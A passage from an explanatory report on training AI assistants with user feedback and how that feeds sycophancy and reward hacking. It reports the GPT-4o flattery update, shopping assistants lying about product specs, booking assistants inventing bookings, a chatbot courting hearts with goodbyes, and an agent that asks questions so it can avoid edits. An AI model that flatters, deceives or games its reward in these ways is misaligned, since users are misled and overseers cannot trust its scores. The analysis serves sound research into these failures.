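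P[Love] had correctly predicted that hearts would increase, but a heart became weaker evidence of a good answer once the chatbot had learned to attract hearts. Han and colleagues had chosen this signal partly because new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later. The live test counted hearts, so it can't show whether the extra hearts also brought people back.

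### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The company could see the problem by Sunday 27 April and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

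OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the change to several adjustments that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the adjustments together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings probably made things worse, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Earlier that week, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had given a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes an OpenAI model designer who said the update also launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from the other causes.

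Before release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and a trial with a small number of users went well. The trial measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to get good ratings should do well on a test that counts ratings, so the trial was a poor check on that part of the training. OpenAI trusted the trial over the testers, and later called this the wrong decision.

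Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy comes from preference training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) measures how strongly learned rewards favour agreement, and finds that this bias predicts which way a model's behaviour drifts. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracks sycophancy through every saved stage of fully open training pipelines, and finds that it arises mainly in pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. Both can be right, because preference training may strengthen sycophancy that began earlier. The second finding is still a reason not to blame sycophancy entirely on users. Developers choose the training data and the weight on each signal, and they tend to benefit when flattery increases use.

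### From ratings to edits, purchases and time

Thumbs-ups are verdicts, and hearts mostly are too, so by the first section's test this evidence is more about stated preferences than actions. How far it applies to actions depends on whether the assistant can get users to take those actions without giving them the benefit.

Edits offer some protection, because flattery won't stop a user from correcting a wrong date in an email she has to send. But an assistant can also reduce editing by making mistakes harder to notice. Suppose a draft contains an error that takes five words to fix. If the user spots it 80 per cent of the time, she edits four words on average. If confident wording lowers that to 20 per cent, the average falls to one, and a reward based on edits rises although the draft is just as wrong. The booking assistant is the extreme case, because users had no way to see the failure.

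Purchases are riskier, since a buyer usually pays before finding out whether the product is suitable. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping assistants on feedback from simulated customers. One version received feedback straight after the conversation. For the other, a language model first simulated the outcome of the customer's decision, such as discovering that a television lacked the required 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues then tested both on 200 people, who had a set requirement to meet and could buy one of three products or nothing:

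| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A benefit of −1 means the person bought something unsuitable, and 0 means they bought nothing. On average, the people using the first assistant would have done better to buy nothing, yet they were just as satisfied at first. That assistant had learned to exaggerate, for example by claiming that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. A reward for completed sales would encourage the same claim. The purchases were hypothetical, but a real shop could run into the same problem and reduce it by rewarding only sales of products that customers keep.

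Time spent is probably the easiest of these signals to raise without helping users, because they can be tempted to continue a session they would rather have ended (see the previous section). Meta's chatbot learned to cut conversations short because users responded to goodbyes with hearts. A reward for time spent would instead train it to ask more follow-up questions, and neither habit has much to do with how long the user needs to talk.

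### When the model names the best action

PCogAlign's objective is to make the user take the action that a language model judges best. This avoids one of the problems above, because the model picks the action before the assistant answers, so the assistant can't improve its score by changing what the user wants. The case for this objective is strongest for someone like the child at the broken swing. She wants to play, and a reward based on what she likes or chooses could favour an answer that lets her. But nearly any parent would want her moved away from danger, and she will probably agree when she is older.

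With an adult, the same objective can lead an assistant to steer them towards a goal they never chose. Suppose a nurse asks whether to leave her job to start a business, and the model rates staying as the best action. An assistant that maximises the probability of this action can score higher by dwelling on the risks and leaving out examples of success. If she stays, the assistant scores well even if she would have preferred to take the chance.

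The objective also doesn't depend on how the assistant gets its result. If an honest warning makes the child leave the swing 80 per cent of the time and a frightening lie does so 95 per cent of the time, the lie scores higher. Including her feelings in the definition of the best action helps, because leaving the swing terrified would no longer count. But a soothing lie, such as that a repairman will arrive in five minutes, could still satisfy the objective by getting her to leave calmly.

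Li and colleagues say they aim to guide people towards better actions. Their ethics statement discusses biased roles and the treatment of annotators, but not the steering of users. Their experiments give no sign that PCogAlign learned to manipulate users. It selects from six candidate answers and never trains on real users' reactions, which puts much less pressure on the policy than Williams and colleagues' repeated rounds of training. With stronger training, it would be sensible to let a model name the action a user should take only in clear cases of danger, and otherwise to ask adults what they are trying to do.

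### Mixing signals and limiting the training

Developers can add other rewards to the one based on users' reactions. OpenAI's account suggests that this works until the balance between the rewards shifts. In Meta's results, helpfulness fell by 4 per cent with the lower weight on hearts and by 16 per cent with the higher one. Han and colleagues found no visible reward hacking at the lower weight, although goodbyes had already nearly tripled. They suggest optimising for hearts only if helpfulness stays high, so that extra hearts can't make up for a worse answer, but they haven't tested this.

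In Williams and colleagues' experiments, adding safety data or a filter was less effective. Even when safety examples made up to 75 per cent of the training data, harmful advice decreased only a little, while the assistant's scores on safety tests improved. Filtering out conversations that GPT-4o-mini judged harmful often helped more. But in the booking setting, the assistant stopped inventing bookings and began talking users out of their trips, which the filter was worse at recognising.

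Limiting how far the policy may drift from its starting point also reduces the damage, but it gives up some real improvement. Limiting how far into the future training counts rewards is less reliable. It would prevent the persuasion in the first example, which takes 17 requests to become worthwhile, but the conversations in which Williams and colleagues found manipulation had only one or two turns. Clickbait raises the score at once and loses the user's trust later, so counting rewards further into the future can discourage it.

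### Judging by earlier or later preferences

Asking users for a considered judgement some time later deals well with false beliefs, as the shopping experiment shows, but not with changed wants. The participants' requirement stayed the same, so they could see that the product didn't meet it. If the assistant had instead convinced a customer that she didn't care about resolution, she might have been just as pleased with the purchase a month later.

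Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine which of a person's changing preferences a reward should use. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he values this at −100 each time, but seeing them turns him into a believer who values it at 100. Judged by his preferences at each moment, three exposures are worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Judged by his initial preferences, they are worth −300. The researchers compare eight possible objectives and find a serious weakness in each. These five are the most relevant here:

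| Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Those the user has at each moment | Changing the user can pay |
| Those the user ends up with | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Those the user had at the start | Can prevent a legitimate change of mind |
| Those the user would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping the user develop better ones |
| All those the user could come to have | May allow the system to do nothing at all |

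Basing the reward on what the user wanted before the interaction protects Bob if he starts as a sceptic. If he starts as a believer, the system will keep him one and pull him back if he begins to have doubts. Such a reward doesn't always prevent influence either. In another example, which the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. A system that serves his initial preferences makes him a poet, then keeps him one against his later wishes.

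Personalised assistants face this problem in ordinary use. In the same paper, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that instruction and order some. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that holding users to their past preferences makes a system less aligned as circumstances change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that developers need to know why a preference changed before they can decide whether to follow it. The assistant should probably respond differently if Alice changed her mind because her doctor gave her the all-clear than if she did so because she had a bad day or because the assistant had spent a month playing down her health worries.

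An assistant could also stay uncertain about which preferences to serve, and avoid anything that would be bad according to a plausible one. In the strictest form, shown in the last row of the table, every version of the user that the system could bring about must be at least as happy with its behaviour as with no system at all. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this requirement. A practical version would have to accept some disagreement between the possible versions of the user. It also shouldn't reward the assistant for becoming more certain, because the assistant could do that by making the user more predictable. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that the requirements should grow with a system's influence. On that view, a code-completion tool needs fewer restrictions than a companion that remembers its user for years.

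Penalties for changing users are more practical than this may suggest. In the recommender simulation, the penalised system earned credit for serving both users' initial preferences and those they would have developed under random recommendations. This reduced engagement by about 30 per cent but raised the value to users, measured by their initial preferences, from −0.08 to 6.21. The value still reached 5.61 when the researchers trained the system on a model of users learned from logs, without access to how the simulated users worked, though real users would be much harder to model.

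### What developers said in 2026

Cursor continues to train on what users do. In their March 2026 post about its coding agent, Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training carries a greater risk of reward hacking, since the model can exploit any part of the system that turns user behaviour into a score. But they argue that hacks are less likely to succeed with real users, who need working code, than on a benchmark. They treat each hack as a bug report and test every new version before release.

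Their own example partly contradicts this. When the agent learned to avoid risky edits by asking questions, the reward never penalised this, and the number of edits would have kept falling sharply. The team found the problem by monitoring how often the agent edited code. Users may quickly notice code that doesn't run, but those in Williams and colleagues' simulation had little chance of noticing the failed bookings, and many people enjoy flattery.

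Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward captures what users want, raising it leads to a better model "by definition". That is true, but this section concerns cases where the reward does not capture what users want. The researchers expect future agents to work for hours before the user returns, which would give the agents less feedback but let users judge a finished result. The signal would then be more like the delayed judgements that worked in the shopping experiment. The researchers are also exploring versions for particular organisations, trained on those organisations' own interactions.
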